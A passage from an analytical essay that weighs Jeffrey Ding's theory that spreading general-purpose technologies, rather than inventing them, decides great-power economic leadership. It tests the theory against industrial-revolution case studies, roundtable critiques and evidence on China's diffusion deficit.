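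This is good evidence that using a technology can matter more than having access to it. It is weaker evidence about competition between great powers. About two-thirds of the data concern countries in the poorest third of the world, while Ding compares large, advanced economies, whose levels of use are probably much closer. Comin and Mestieri also don't try to explain why intensity diverged, so their results can't show that engineering skills were the cause.

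### An illustrative example with two countries

A small model shows how a country can invent a technology and still fall behind. The numbers are invented. Suppose that two countries start with economies of the same size, and that a new technology would raise output by 40 percent if every firm adopted it. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end:

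gain in year t = G × a(t), where a(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here G is the full gain of 40 percent, a(t) is the share of firms that have adopted the technology, k sets the speed of adoption and m is the year when half of firms have adopted it. Both countries have k = 0.2. Country A invents the technology in year 0 and reaches the halfway point in year 30. Country B starts three years later but reaches it in year 23.

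| Year | Adopted share, A | Gain in output, A | Adopted share, B | Gain in output, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| 25 | 26.9% | 10.8% | 59.9% | 23.9% |
| 40 | 88.1% | 35.2% | 96.8% | 38.7% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 39.3% | 99.6% | 39.8% |

A gains almost nothing from its head start. When B begins in year 3, fewer than 1 in 200 of A's firms have adopted the technology, and A's output is less than 0.2 percent higher than before. By year 25, B has gained more than twice as much as A. To match B's gain in that year, A would need a version of the technology about 2.2 times as valuable, which would raise output by about 89 percent at full adoption. A lead in invention could therefore make up for slow diffusion only if A's technology stayed far better than anything B could obtain.

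But B's advantage shrinks to half a percentage point by year 50, because A follows the same path seven years later. Over the whole period, the delay still costs A output worth about 2.8 times what it produced in a year before the invention. That output might have paid for factories or armed forces.

The gap would be permanent only if the countries also differed in how intensively they use the technology. If A ended up using it half as intensively as B, and so gained half as much, A's output would level off 20 percent above where it started and B's 40 percent above. B's economy would then remain about 17 percent larger than A's. Ding's theory therefore explains lasting power more convincingly when it concerns how thoroughly countries use a technology than when it concerns only how soon they use it.

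The model assumes that the inventor is slower to adopt. It shows what follows if that happens, but gives no reason to expect it.

### The limits Ding sets

The country that invents a technology may well also adopt it faster. In testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding accepted that innovation capacity and diffusion capacity often go together. The country that pioneers a method has a head start in spreading it, and foreign firms can struggle to copy it because much of the practical knowledge stays with the people who developed it. His thesis mentions historical work on electricity which found that countries whose firms were at the forefront of invention could also adopt electric power widely with less difficulty.

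Ding claims that the two capacities sometimes diverge, and that when they do, diffusion capacity better predicts long-run growth. As evidence, Ding cites Jakob Madsen's estimate that 93 percent of the growth in total factor productivity in the countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of which are rich, came from knowledge that originated abroad. He also cites Michelle Alexopoulos's finding that research spending and patenting were worse predictors of later changes in productivity than measures of how widely information about new products and processes had spread.

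Madsen's figure is weaker evidence about a contest between great powers than it seems, because most OECD members are small or medium-sized and nearly all the world's research takes place outside any one of them. The foreign share is probably lower for the United States, which does much more research of its own. Alexopoulos's result is closer to the evidence Ding needs, because it compares measures of invention with measures of dissemination.

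The theory concerns long-run economic growth among advanced economies. Ding (2023) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that innovation might deserve priority over diffusion when the concern is national prestige, control of global supply chains or military power. The only country able to make a critical component can threaten to withhold it, even if its own firms adopt new technology slowly. But Ding thinks diffusion can matter in these areas too, since an army can be the first to field a new system and still take years to equip most of its units.

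His theory directly contradicts the claim that early dominance of the AI industry would bring lasting economic leadership, but because of these limits, it gives much less reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's scenario of a decisive military lead.

### Recognising the right technology in time

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on Ding's book in the journal *Asia Policy*, contains criticisms from five scholars and Ding's response. One of the five was Daniel Drezner, whose phrase "near-monopoly on innovation" had become a standard summary of leading-sector theory. In the roundtable, Drezner agreed with Ding that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors and too little to general-purpose technologies, but he doubted that governments could use Ding's theory.

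Drezner's main objection is that people can identify general-purpose technologies only in retrospect. A government that trained a generation of AI engineers would have prepared for the wrong revolution if green energy turned out to have wider uses. He therefore calls the contrast between general-purpose technologies and leading sectors "a distinction without a difference".

Ding replies that perfect forecasts are impossible but useful early measures exist. Sergio Petralia developed one that counts the different technological classes of patents that use vocabulary related to a technology. A technology whose vocabulary appears only in patents for medical instruments probably has narrow uses, while one whose vocabulary also appears in patents for vehicles, crops and textiles is more likely to be general-purpose.

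Patents can show this breadth years before productivity rises, which partly answers Drezner. But they can't identify a technology that hardly anyone has patented yet, and they record inventions rather than what firms use. Victor Seow, a historian of technology at the same roundtable, warns that figures on use can also mislead, since technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven in practice and easily overstated. Identifying AI as a broad technology is less of a problem than usual, because supporters of a race also expect the technology to spread through most industries.

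Drezner also points out that if diffusion takes decades, a power transition begins long before anyone can see it. Elected politicians have little reason to act on that timescale, and Drezner fears that even the best grand strategy would be useless against a country that spreads technology faster. That fear is too strong, because a government that can improve training can speed up diffusion.

Ding thinks politicians sometimes do look that far ahead. His example is the training programmes for scientists and engineers in America's 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, provided the government carries them out in full. He adds that leaders can learn from research what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. Beyond that, he says, his job was to find out how technology affects the rise of great powers, and policymakers' job is to work out how to use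 the answer.

### Politics, institutions and foreign suppliers

Drezner also complains that the theory is "devoid of politics". New technology creates losers as well as winners, and the losers may resist it. In their joint review of the book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen call political barriers to diffusion "firewalls". They cite efforts by the Trump administration and Congress to block the development of renewable energy.

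Ding concedes that his book does not explain why some countries build better skill infrastructure than others, but he suggests one political reason. Spreading a technology benefits many different groups, while supporting a leading industry benefits only a few. Three chip companies that would share a subsidy worth billions have much more reason to lobby for it than a hundred thousand firms have to lobby for a training programme that would help each of them a little. Governments may therefore favour the leading industry even when diffusion would do more for growth. Ding also raises, as a question for research, whether countries with decentralised science and technology systems might build better skill infrastructure because those systems might be more responsive to changing demand for engineering skills.

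Wei and Solingen want to know which institutions work, and they worry that Ding infers good institutions from good results. If a country's training counts as effective only because diffusion later succeeded, no case could contradict the theory. Ding answers that skill infrastructure has changed form, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but has always served to widen and systematise engineering knowledge.

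A definition by function helps historians compare different periods, but it doesn't remove the circularity. Researchers would have to measure the function separately from the result, for example by counting how many engineers a country trained in a new field before its industries adopted the technology. A country with many engineers but little diffusion would then count against Ding. Even a successful test would not show whether a government should fund universities, apprenticeships or evening classes.

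Wei and Solingen also think the theory focuses too much on what happens inside a country. Firms increasingly rely on foreign platforms, technical standards and components, and the recent disruption of East Asian semiconductor supply chains has shown how political rivalry can interfere with access to them. A country might have excellent engineers and still be unable to buy what they need. Ding doesn't answer this point in his published response, although the point affects his assumption that advanced economies can soon copy or license each other's inventions.

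In the two-country model, B is seven years ahead of A in adoption. If A refused to supply the technology and delayed B by seven years, their gains would be equal. With a ten-year delay, B would have gained only about 6.7 percent by year 25, compared with A's 10.8 percent. A delay of two or three years would still leave B ahead. Control over supply can therefore give the inventor an advantage even when its rival is better at diffusion, but only if the rival can't find a substitute for a long time.

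Finally, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could help spread itself. Ding's explanation depends on a shortage of people who can adapt a new technology to each workplace. If AI systems could do much of that work, a country with few engineers would be at less of a disadvantage. Firms would still have to change how they work, and makers and users would still depend on each other's investments. But the size of a country's engineering workforce would be a poorer predictor of how fast AI spreads there.

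## Whether the industrial revolutions support the diffusion theory

Ding tests his theory on three contests for economic leadership: Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution, the American and German challenge to Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. By some counts, these contests cover every industrial revolution so far, so he had little room to pick favourable cases. He does not study other challengers that matter to the theory, such as the Soviet Union, as separate cases.

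In each case, Ding first establishes whether and when one country pulled ahead in productivity. He then lists the important new technologies of the period and sorts them into leading sectors and general-purpose technologies. Next, he compares events with the two theories' predictions about how soon growth came, whether the winner led in making the technology or in using it, and how many industries shared in the growth. Finally, he asks whether the winner was better at training engineers and considers rival explanations such as foreign threats.

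A rising country is likely to be good at both making and using new technology, so cases where leadership changed hands can often fit both theories. Japan is more informative because it led in important new industries, as leading-sector theory requires, yet never overtook the United States. Wei and Solingen regard this as strong support for diffusion theory.

### Britain, 1780–1840

In 1750 Britain made slightly more manufactured goods per person than France. By 1800 it made about 1.8 times as much per person, by 1830 twice as much and by 1860 more than three times as much, according to Paul Bairoch's estimates, which Kennedy uses in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. Many accounts put cotton at the center of this rise. New machines let British mills spin cotton far more cheaply than anyone could by hand, and by the mid-1830s cotton goods were nearly half of British exports.

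The objection from diffusion theory is that cotton's growth peaked long before national productivity accelerated. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 1985 that cotton output grew by almost 13 percent a year in the 1780s, then by between 4 and 7 percent a year in each of the next four decades. In 1992 Crafts and Knick Harley put growth in national total factor productivity at about 0.1 percent a year from 1760 to 1801, 0.35 percent from 1801 to 1831 and 0.8 percent from 1831 to 1860.

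This is weaker evidence against cotton than it seems, because cotton's contribution to national growth rose after its own growth rate had peaked. An industry's contribution is its growth rate multiplied by its share of the economy. In the early 1780s cotton was at most 1 percent of national income, so growth of 13 percent a year added at most about 0.13 percentage points. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimate that its share was 7 or 8 percent by 1812, when growth of 5.6 percent a year added about 0.4 points.

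Ding gives the main role to iron, especially its slow spread through other industries. In the 1780s Henry Cort found a way to make wrought iron using coal instead of scarce charcoal. British furnaces produced about 70,000 tons of pig iron in 1788, 680,000 in 1830 and 1.4 million in 1840. Early textile machines were mostly wooden. As iron became cheaper and toolmakers such as Henry Maudslay learned to cut it accurately, builders replaced the wooden parts with iron ones that ran faster and lasted longer. The same lathes and planing machines could shape parts for looms, pumps, steam engines and locomotives.

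Historians disagree about how many British industries became more productive. Peter Temin argued in 1997 that if only cotton and a few others had, Britain should have started to import most other manufactures. Instead, it kept exporting a wide range of them, which suggests broad improvement. Harley and Crafts replied in 2000 that Britain had to export goods to pay for the imported food its growing population needed. In their simulation, Britain exported these other manufactures even if their industries had hardly improved. The trade figures therefore neither confirm nor refute diffusion theory's prediction of broad growth.

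The best evidence on British skills comes from Meisenzahl and Mokyr, who assembled a database of 759 engineers and mechanics of the Industrial Revolution. Most had learned their trade as apprentices, and formal education played a minor part. More than 40 percent never took out a patent. Many published their work or took part in technical debates, which helped spread useful methods. Meisenzahl and Mokyr also found that the textile industry followed different patterns, and warned against generalizing from it to the whole economy.

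The database covers the kind of people Ding's theory depends on, but only in Britain, so it can't show that France had fewer of them. It also records people notable enough to have left a biography, while the theory is about ordinary engineers. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Gao, 2025), a review of Ding's book in the journal *Dynamis*, suggests that Ding should say more about how artisan networks and informal apprenticeship made up for Britain's weak higher education. Some of the formal institutions also appeared only after Britain had been ahead for decades. London's mechanics' institute opened in 1823, and the Institution of Mechanical Engineers was founded in 1847.

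A comparison within England provides firmer evidence that skills mattered. Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda (2023) studied why some English counties industrialised between the 1760s and the 1830s while others did not. Industry grew where wages were initially low and mechanical skills high. Literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little. Because the skills came before the growth, industry is less likely to have created its own mechanics. But the differences between Lancashire and Sussex may have different causes from those between Britain and France.

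Britain also tried to keep its technology to itself by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Smugglers and emigrants often evaded the rules, and the Lancashire mechanic William Cockerill was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. The rules still complicate Ding's assumption that rivals could soon obtain the same technology. Some of France's delay may have come from restricted access or two decades of war with Britain rather than from a shortage of mechanics.

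### The United States, Germany and Britain, 1870–1914

Before the First World War, the United States passed Britain in output per person, while Germany narrowed the gap. These are the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, in dollars of constant value:

| Output per person | 1870 | 1913 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,445 | 5,301 | 1.8% |
| Britain | 3,190 | 4,921 | 1.0% |
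| Germany | 1,839 | 3,648 | 1.6% |

Germany's dominance of a new science-based industry, synthetic dyes, did not bring it economic leadership. An English chemist, William Perkin, made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but German firms such as BASF, Bayer and Hoechst hired university chemists, built research laboratories and took over the industry. By the eve of the First World War, Germany made over 85 percent of the world's dyestuffs, yet its output per person was 26 percent below Britain's and 31 percent below America's.

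The dye monopoly did give Germany another kind of power. American textile mills imported most of their dyes from Germany and ran short when the war cut off supplies. In 1916 a German cargo submarine, the *Deutschland*, slipped past the British blockade to deliver dyes to Baltimore. This fits Ding's concession that innovation may matter more than diffusion when a country wants control over supply chains.

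Ding attributes the American lead to interchangeable manufacture, the production of parts so alike that any of them fits any copy of the product. A traditional gunsmith filed each part of a gun's lock until it fitted the parts around it. American armouries used gauges and specialised machine tools, such as milling machines, so that workers could assemble locks with much less filing. In 1963 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described how these tools moved from one industry to another. Makers of sewing machines, and later of bicycles and cars, needed the same kind of accurate metal-cutting as gunmakers, so toolmakers who solved a problem for one customer could sell the solution to the others.

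Britain had invented many of the basic machine tools and could buy the American ones. In the 1850s its government sent experts to the United States and equipped the Enfield rifle factory with American machines. So the two countries differed more in how widely their industries used such machines than in whether they had access to them. Britain's engineering firms often made goods to each customer's specification, so they had less use for machines that made thousands of identical parts.

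As evidence that growth was broad-based, Ding cites a calculation that only 29 percent of American productivity growth came from the "great inventions", the economist Robert Gordon's name for technologies such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and modern chemicals. This is evidence against attributing America's rise to a few spectacular new industries. But the other 71 percent includes every other source of growth, and the calculation does not measure how much of it came from machine tools.

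Stephen Broadberry's 1998 comparison of productivity by sector in Britain, the United States and Germany is the hardest evidence for Ding to reconcile with his theory. Output per worker in American manufacturing was about twice the British level around 1870 and still about twice around 1910. Over the same period, output per worker in the whole American economy rose from about 90 percent of the British level to about 118 percent. Broadberry concluded that the United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of agriculture and by becoming relatively more productive in services, and that Germany did much the same.

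If the spread of machine tools through manufacturing was the main cause of the United States overtaking Britain, the American lead in manufacturing should have widened between 1870 and 1910. In Broadberry's figures, it hardly did. The figures do not rule out a smaller role for machine tools. British manufacturing was improving too, so American manufacturing had to improve equally fast to stay at twice its level. Interchangeable manufacture also produced the typewriters that reorganised American offices and the reapers that let fewer people harvest crops.

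The evidence on training has a similar problem. In 1862, when Congress granted the states land to pay for colleges teaching agriculture and the "mechanic arts", the United States had 6 engineering schools. By 1917 it had 126. The number of engineers graduating each year rose from about 100 in 1870 to 4,300 on the eve of the First World War, according to the historian David Noble. This growth came too late to explain why American factory workers already produced twice as much as British ones in 1870. Those factories relied on mechanics who had learned in workshops, as British mechanics had.

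Graduate numbers also don't clearly separate the United States from Germany. Historians of British education often quote a figure of about 3,000 new graduate engineers a year for Germany in 1913. That is about 45 per million people, compared with about 44 per million in the United States. The degrees were not equivalent, and Ding's argument concerns mechanical engineers specifically. Still, these numbers give little reason to think that the United States beat Germany because it trained more engineers. They fit the contrast with Britain much better, because British universities produced far fewer graduate engineers.

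### Japan and the United States, 1960–2000

By the late 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and made about half of the world's semiconductors, including most of its memory chips. American politicians and business leaders feared that Japan would become the leading economic power. Ding accepts that Japan met the conditions of leading-sector theory, because its new industries grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990.

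Productivity growth then slowed in Japan and rose in the United States. Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott estimated in 2002 that growth in Japan's total factor productivity had fallen from 2.4 percent a year between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2 percent between 1991 and 2000. In the United States, output per hour began to grow about 1 percentage point a year faster in the second half of the 1990s. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated in 2000 that the use of information technology and more efficient production of computers and chips together accounted for about two-thirds of this acceleration.

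Ding attributes the contrast to the spread of computers, which the American economy adopted more widely, and the gap grew in the 1990s. Services were especially important. A supermarket chain that records each sale electronically can reorder goods automatically, cut its stocks and plan deliveries from a central warehouse. Its gains depend little on which country made the computer. Seow summarises Ding as arguing that computers did not change Japanese services deeply enough to raise productivity on a large scale. Ding links the difference to training. American universities established computer science as a separate discipline and expanded it quickly, awarding about 2,400 bachelor's degrees in the field in 1971 and about 42,000 in 1986, well before the productivity surge.

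The size of Japan's slowdown is uncertain. Firms in a recession keep workers and machines they don't fully use, so they look less efficient than they are. Takuji Kawamoto corrected for this in 2005 and found little sign that Japanese technical progress had slowed in the 1990s. Hayashi and Prescott accepted the slowdown and suspected it was caused by policies that kept inefficient firms and declining industries going. Japan's stock and property markets had also collapsed at the start of the decade. Diffusion theory can explain why computers did less for Japan than for the United States, but a financial crisis is a more natural explanation for a slowdown that began so abruptly.

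A defender of leading-sector theory could also say that the United States had regained the lead in the industries that mattered. American firms retook the lead in semiconductor sales from Japanese firms in 1993. Intel controlled the design of the main processor for personal computers, Microsoft their operating system, and American companies led the early commercial internet. Political economists called this pattern "Wintelism", after Windows and Intel, and Ding treats it as a rival explanation.

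How much Wintelism supports leading-sector theory depends on where the productivity gains appeared. The McKinsey Global Institute traced nearly all of the acceleration in American productivity growth after 1995 to six of 59 industries. Two of them made semiconductors and computers, which fits leading-sector theory. The others included retailing, wholesaling and securities trading, which mostly used technology made elsewhere. The surge therefore extended beyond computer makers but was concentrated in a few industries, and it came partly from improvements in management, such as Wal-Mart's.

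Japan's experience shows that leading in prominent new industries is not enough. It is less clear that slow diffusion stopped Japan, because its loss of leadership in electronics, its financial crisis and America's faster computerisation all came within a few years of one another.

### Software engineers across many countries

Ding's book adds a statistical test to its historical case studies. According to Wei and Solingen, the test includes countries beyond the great powers and examines the link between software engineering training and computerisation. Gao reports that it covers both developed and emerging economies from 1995 to 2020, and that the results support the theory.

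A larger sample helps with one weakness of the case studies, which is that in only three contests, almost any difference between the winner and the loser could pass for the cause. If countries with better training also computerise more across a whole sample, chance is a less likely explanation. But the test covers only the step from training to computerisation, so a strong result would not show that computerisation raised productivity, or that higher productivity changed the balance of power. Most of the countries in the sample could never be great powers, and the period begins after Japan's challenge had failed.

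Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Computerisation can increase the supply of programmers, and rich countries can afford both computers and universities. Statisticians can adjust for income and check whether computerisation or the supply of programmers grew first, but another cause, such as competition between firms, might still promote both.

Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2012) came closer to isolating a cause by comparing firms inside one country. They found that American-owned businesses in Britain got more productivity out of information technology than businesses owned by other foreign multinationals. When an American company bought a British establishment, its computers became more productive. All these businesses could hire from the same pool of British engineers, so the supply of engineers can't explain the difference. Bloom and colleagues attributed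 most of it to American firms' stricter management of people, such as promoting good performers and removing poor ones. Their result supports Ding's view that using a technology well is an advantage of its own, but it also suggests that engineering skills are only part of what a country needs.

### Choosing the technology

Ding's theory would be much easier to test if everyone agreed in advance on the general-purpose technology of each period. Most economists would name steam for the first industrial revolution, electricity for the second and computers for the third, but of these, Ding's cases centre only on computers.

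The timing of steam and electricity fits the economic rise of Britain and the United States poorly. In 1830 British steam engines supplied about 165,000 horsepower, no more than water wheels did. Crafts found in 2004 that steam had contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's invention. Electricity raised American manufacturing productivity chiefly in the 1920s, after the United States had already overtaken Britain. Ding therefore relies on technologies that arrived earlier, namely iron and interchangeable manufacture.

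Ding has a good defence for counting interchangeable manufacture as a general-purpose technology. Rosenberg described the wide reach of machine tools in 1963, three decades before Bresnahan and Trajtenberg defined general-purpose technologies and half a century before Ding used the example. The tools kept improving, served many industries and led to new products in them, so a historian who knew nothing of power transitions could reasonably have classed them as general-purpose.

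The choice of decisive technology is less secure in the British case. Ding's thesis considers iron, the steam engine and the factory system, and concentrates on iron. Two reviewers of the later book describe the decisive technology differently: Drezner as mechanisation and the factory system, and Gao as steam. "Mechanisation" is broad enough to include the cotton mills that are supposed to represent the other theory.

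The lists also overlap, since Ding's candidates for Britain's leading sectors are cotton, iron and steam power, and iron and steam are on the other list too. Gao makes the same complaint about tables in the book. The leading-sector theorists Modelski and Thompson had already named cotton and iron as the industries of Britain's first wave. The success of iron therefore can't be used to choose between the theories. Knowing whether Britain gained more from selling iron or from using iron machinery in other industries could settle the question, but historians have no precise measure of that.

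The time allowed for diffusion makes the problem worse. Computers took roughly 50 years to strongly affect American productivity, electricity about 40, and steam about 100. If the delay can be anywhere from 40 to 100 years, a historian can usually find some widely used technology that appeared at a suitable time before a country's rise. Ding could answer this criticism by stating beforehand which technologies qualify and how long each should take, then testing those predictions on countries and periods he had not studied.

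### Whether the concept explains growth

Some economic historians doubt the concept of a general-purpose technology. In *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008), Alexander Field argued that its criteria are loose and that scholars have applied the label to too many things. Field preferred an older method, in which a historian estimates how much more a country would have had to spend to manage without the technology. Because the estimate is a sum of money, historians can use it to compare broad technologies with narrow ones. A narrow technology that many people rely on could be worth more than a broad one with close substitutes.

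Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou (2014) tested the concept of general-purpose technologies on electricity. They compared electric power in the manufacturing industries of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century, and looked for the surge in productivity that many models of such technologies predict. They found no general surge, and the gains differed greatly between countries even though all were electrifying.

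This result is a bigger problem for Ding than Field's is. His argument depends on wider use of a technology raising productivity, and here it often did not. Ding could reply that attaching a motor to old line shafts counts as electrification but changes little, so countries with similar amounts of electric power may have used it in very different ways. That reply is plausible, but he would then have to measure how thoroughly factories reorganised, rather than rely on figures for motors or computers alone.

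The findings of Gerben Bakker, Crafts and Pieter Woltjer (2019) fit neither theory. They recalculated American productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 and found it spread across many sectors rather than dominated by a handful of leading industries. But they also rejected the idea that one dominant technology, such as electricity, had raised productivity across the whole economy, and found that the improvements came from many sources. If the same was true before 1899, Ding is right that broad growth mattered but traces too much of it to a single technology. A country could then do well by being good at adopting new methods in general, which is close to his idea of diffusion capacity but would make the choice of technology less important.

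### Markets, resources and population

Ding does not claim to fully explain why these countries rose. In a podcast interview with the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE, 2025), he said he was asking the narrower question of how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. This is a reasonable limit for a book, but it leaves open how much of each outcome technology explains.

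Population growth explains much of the American economy's growth relative to Britain's. On Maddison's figures, the two economies were almost the same size in 1870, and by 1913 the American economy was 2.3 times as large. The American population grew from 1.3 to 2.1 times the British, while output per person rose from 77 to 108 percent of the British level. Measured in logarithms, so that the two contributions add up, about 60 percent of the change in relative size came from population and 40 percent from output per person. Immigration and high birth rates therefore did more than productivity to make the American economy larger than Britain's, but they do not explain the relative rise in output per person.

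Part of the efficiency may have come from resources and markets. Gavin Wright showed in 1990 that American manufactured exports in this period relied heavily on minerals such as iron ore, copper, coal and oil, and that the reliance grew between about 1880 and 1920. American factories also sold to a huge domestic market without internal tariffs. A machine that makes one part cheaply pays for itself only if the owner can sell many copies, so market size could explain why interchangeable manufacture spread faster in America than in Europe. In that case diffusion would still have raised productivity, but skill infrastructure would explain less of the diffusion, and a country that copied America's engineering schools without its market would have gained less.

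David Kang, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, argues in the *Asia Policy* roundtable that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had far fewer people. He puts the 1990s populations at 130 million for Japan and 350 million for the United States, and infers that Japan would have needed three times the American output per person to have an equally large economy. If he is right, neither theory of technology is needed to explain why Japan failed to catch up.

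Ding answers that the relevant measure combines economic size with efficiency, and that Japan ranked among the top six powers by that measure. He puts Japan's population at about half of America's, which is closer to the census figures than Kang's ratio. He adds that in the early 1990s, Japan's output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output reached 71 percent.

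Those two percentages can't both be based on the same prices. A country with half of America's population and 85 percent of its output per person has an economy about 43 percent as large. The 71 percent figure makes sense only at the market exchange rates of the time, when the yen was exceptionally strong. Adjusted for what money could buy in each country, Japan's output per person would have had to be about twice America's for its economy to be as large. Kang is right that Japan was unlikely to become the larger economy, though he overstates the gap.

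But his argument does not explain why Japan stopped catching up in productivity in the 1990s, since Japan had already raised its output per person for four decades despite having fewer people. Ding's main subject is differences in productivity, so the case is still largely useful as a test of what makes a large economy more efficient, though it is a weaker example of technology alone preventing a power transition.

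Kang also thinks that Japan became complacent and avoided necessary reforms, an explanation that Ding's published reply does not address. Japan's economy grew by 0.97 percent a year between 1990 and 2019, and Kang calculates that with growth of 3 percent it would have ended the period at about $11 trillion instead of $6.2 trillion. His explanation may partly account for the slow spread of technology. Japan's law on large retail stores, for example, let small shopkeepers delay the opening of big competitors, which had the most to gain from computerised stock control. More computer scientists would not have changed that law, so politics would then be the deeper cause, and it would have affected productivity by slowing diffusion.

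### How much three cases can support

The strength of the support for diffusion theory depends heavily on the quality of each case. Suppose the two theories start out equally likely. If each case is three times as probable under diffusion theory as under leading-sector theory, and the cases are independent, three of them raise the odds to 27 to 1. If each is only one and a half times as probable, the odds are about 3.4 to 1, or a 77 percent chance that diffusion theory is the better of the two. If the British case also provides no evidence because iron is on both lists, the odds fall to 2.25 to 1. The disputes over dates and definitions make the lower figures more reasonable than the first.

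The calculation also leaves out explanations that neither theory offers. In all three contests the more successful country had a relatively free market economy, while Germany and Japan relied more on coordination between banks, firms and the state. Political scientists call such differences "varieties of capitalism", and three cases are too few to separate their effects from those of engineering education. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because Britain also had a free market economy when the United States overtook it. Foreign threats are a weaker explanation, since the United States rose before 1914 with weak neighbours and a small army.

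The evidence against leading-sector theory is stronger than the evidence for Ding's alternative, because it doesn't depend on choosing the right general-purpose technology. Germany dominated dyes and Japan dominated memory chips, and neither country became the most productive large economy. These examples refute a rule that leadership in a prominent new industry brings leadership of the world economy, but they don't rule out that a much larger industry or a longer monopoly would have done so. The historical cases also make it likely that wide use of technology contributed to American productivity growth, above all in the 1990s. They are much weaker evidence that engineering education was the main reason for it.

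## The claim that China is weak at spreading technology

If economic leadership depends more on using technology than on inventing it, patents, research papers and research budgets are a poor guide to China's prospects. Ding thinks American officials rely on them too much. *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023) pointed out to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that its 2022 annual report used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" only twice.

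Ding argues that China has a diffusion deficit, meaning that its diffusion capacity lags well behind its innovation capacity. The opposite is a diffusion surplus. Anyone who judges a country with a deficit by its inventions will overestimate it, and Ding expects such a country to have trouble sustaining its rise. Because the term compares two abilities of the same country, a country can have a deficit and still use technology more widely than most others, if it is even better at inventing.

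### The Soviet precedent

*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) uses the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970 as its model case. Soon after launching Sputnik, the Soviet Union was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. By 1970 it spent 3.28 percent of its output on research and development (R&D), the highest share in the world, compared with 2.57 percent in the United States. Many Western observers expected it to become the leading technological power, but its productivity growth slowed badly in the 1970s.

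They had missed how slowly new technology spread through Soviet industry, and steelmaking is an example. Mills traditionally poured molten steel into moulds, let the blocks cool and then reheated them for rolling. In continuous casting, the steel passes through a water-cooled mould and comes out as one long strand, which saves fuel and wastes less metal. Soviet engineers pioneered the process, yet in 1980 Soviet mills made only 10.7 percent of their steel that way, while Japanese mills made 59 percent.

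American mills were also slow, making only about 20 percent of their steel by continuous casting that year, so this figure alone isn't enough to establish a diffusion deficit. Ding cites broader evidence in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, a September 2024 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. In a comparison of several countries across nine fields of technology, the Soviet Union came first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them.

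Soviet factory managers had good reasons to avoid new machines. As the economist Joseph Berliner explained in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), they earned bonuses for meeting output targets. Stopping a production line to install new equipment put the bonus at risk, and if the equipment worked, planners were likely to raise the next target. A factory that kept its old methods didn't lose customers to a better one, because planners decided who supplied whom. Zakhar Sirotkin, a design engineer at a Belorussian vehicle plant, complained that executives had too little economic incentive to switch to the latest equipment, and that the government's economic reform had not provided any.

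In 1969, analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded that the average technology in use in every major branch of Soviet industry was behind that of the United States and Western Europe. They were looking at ordinary factories, and a count of inventions would have been a poor measure of the technology in use there. The problem lasted, and the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* describes Mikhail Gorbachev still urging officials in 1987 to move computers, robots and automated machine tools into industry faster.

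Critics later accused the agency of failing to foresee the Soviet decline. The historian Marc Trachtenberg quotes several of them, including a *Newsweek* columnist who in 1994 called the agency's estimate of the size of the Soviet economy a "monumental miscalculation". Whether or not that criticism is fair, the 1969 assessment shows that analysts could detect a diffusion deficit before the economy stalled.

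The causes of the Soviet deficit are less relevant to China. Most Chinese firms can keep their profits and can lose customers to competitors. Soviet factories lacked these incentives to adopt better methods. The Soviet case shows that a diffusion deficit can exist and mislead foreigners, but evidence that China has one must come from China.

### Splitting an innovation index in two

Ding's main evidence comes from the Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The index combines about 80 indicators into one score, and China usually does well on it. In his Senate testimony, Ding sorted indicators from the 2020 edition into two sets. One measured innovation capacity and included the quality of a country's top three universities and the R&D spending of its top three firms. The other measured diffusion capacity and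 included the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each set.

The table gives his results along with his other main comparisons.

| Measure | Date of data | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation indicators | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank, diffusion indicators | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank for access to and use of digital technology | 2017 | 83 | 16 |
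| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | less than half the US rate | over 85% |
| Universities meeting a minimum AI research standard | 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

China ranked about two places behind the United States in innovation and about 20 behind in diffusion. Cloud computing, the renting of computing power and software over the internet, matters because many firms would get AI that way. Ding adds in *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024) that by 2020 fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun projects to use data-based predictions in their business. He regards mobile payments, which had impressed Allison and Schmidt, as an exception. Chinese consumers took up digital services quickly, but businesses were much slower.

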